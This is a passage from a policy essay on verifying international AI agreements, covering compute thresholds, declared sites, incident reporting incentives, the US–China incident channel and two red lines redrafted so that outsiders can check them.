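A proxy works best when the rule covers everything that looks alike. Coe and Vaynman give the example of interwar armies, which could convert civilian vehicles to military use. A ban on making any motor vehicles would have been easy to check but absurdly expensive. Similarly, a limit on all large training runs is easier to check than a limit on dangerous ones, because inspectors don't have to decide which runs are dangerous. But the broader limit also blocks useful models. It needs regular revision too because, as Daley notes, developers can add capabilities without a new training run by letting a model reason for longer.

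Declarations let inspectors compare what they find with what a government said. An undeclared site is a breach, so inspectors who find one don't have to establish what its chips were doing. Governments can also forbid concealment. The 1972 missile agreement prohibited each side from deliberately hiding missiles from the other's satellites, and an AI agreement could similarly prohibit hiding a data centre's cooling equipment. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes verifying nuclear limits through remote sensing, with the host country's cooperation but without on-site visits.

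Somebody still has to compare the declarations with the evidence. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and expects a multilateral AI treaty to need to combine existing inspection systems. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that the number of parties was the main predictor of the type of inspection. They recommend starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, while building the institutions for a larger treaty.

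Incident reports help most with accidents that only the developer can see. But a developer will be reluctant to report if doing so brings the same penalty as being caught. If outsiders would discover a hidden incident only 20 percent of the time, the penalty for concealment must be more than five times the penalty for reporting for a developer to expect a lower penalty by reporting. A law could achieve this by reducing fines for prompt reports, though too large a reduction would leave developers with little reason to prevent incidents.

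The United States and China have agreed to create only one of these measures, the incident channel between them. American officials proposed it before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, and CBS News reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The AI arrangements include no verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, 2026). The channel can't prove a breach, but it may stop one government from retaliating over an accident or a false report.

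According to War on the Rocks, a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between the two countries in spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963 and used it to avoid misunderstandings during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In October 2016, Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election, but the warning could not make Russia admit anything.

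The US–China channel would be more useful if both governments agreed beforehand on what to report. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings, a narrow scope, shared definitions and routine information exchange. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests beginning with misuse by non-state groups, including AI-enabled cyber incidents. That seems a sensible start because neither government would have to admit wrongdoing.

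### Two red lines rewritten

A use-based line on cyberattacks might say that no state may use AI to carry out an autonomous cyberattack. A version that outsiders could check might have two parts:

- No state may carry out a cyber operation that interrupts another country's hospitals, electricity or water for more than an hour.
- Every state must make AI developers keep a year of records of what their agents did and were told to do, and report any intrusion to the victim's government within three days of discovering it.

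A development-based line might say that no one may build an AI system capable of escaping human control. A checkable version could also have two parts:

- No one may run a group of connected AI chips equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s at an undeclared site.
- No one may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and declared sites must give inspectors continuous records of how they use their chips.

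| Version | Gains | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous cyberattacks | Covers quiet theft as well as damage | Victims can't prove that AI acted alone |
| Ban on interrupting essential services, with records and reports | Victims can prove the harm, and developers must disclose accidents | Allows most spying and is no longer only about AI |
| Ban on systems that could escape control | Targets the danger directly | Tests can't show that a system is safe |
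| Ban on undeclared sites and very large runs | Outsiders can find a breach before training ends | Allows dangerous small models and forbids harmless large ones |

Under the cyber version, NotPetya would have broken the ban on interrupting services because it disrupted hospitals in Ukraine, although Ukraine would still have needed to show that Russia was responsible. The Medicare intrusion would not have broken that ban, but OpenAI's 30-day delay would have broken the reporting rule, and Australia could have proved this from the dates alone.

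A state could still use an open-weight model to steal files or hide in a power company's network without breaking either part of the ban. Drafters could extend the ban to any intrusion into essential services, but the major powers spy on such networks, so they would be much less likely to sign.

The rewritten red line on training would give outsiders more time. If they took 90 days to spot a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents by satellite and inspectors needed another 30 to get in, 169 of the run's 289 days would remain to stop it. The undeclared site would already be a breach, so inspectors would not have to test a half-trained model for dangerous abilities. With 20,000 H100-equivalents, the run would take about 145 days, leaving about 25 to stop it.

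This version gives up control over small sites. An undeclared group of 1,000 chips could legally reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 289 days, which is ten times the FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Their 16-chip threshold for declarations covers far more of the danger but would be almost impossible to enforce from outside. Drafters could also require declarations from smaller sites, as long as they didn't claim that satellites would catch everyone who ignored the rule.
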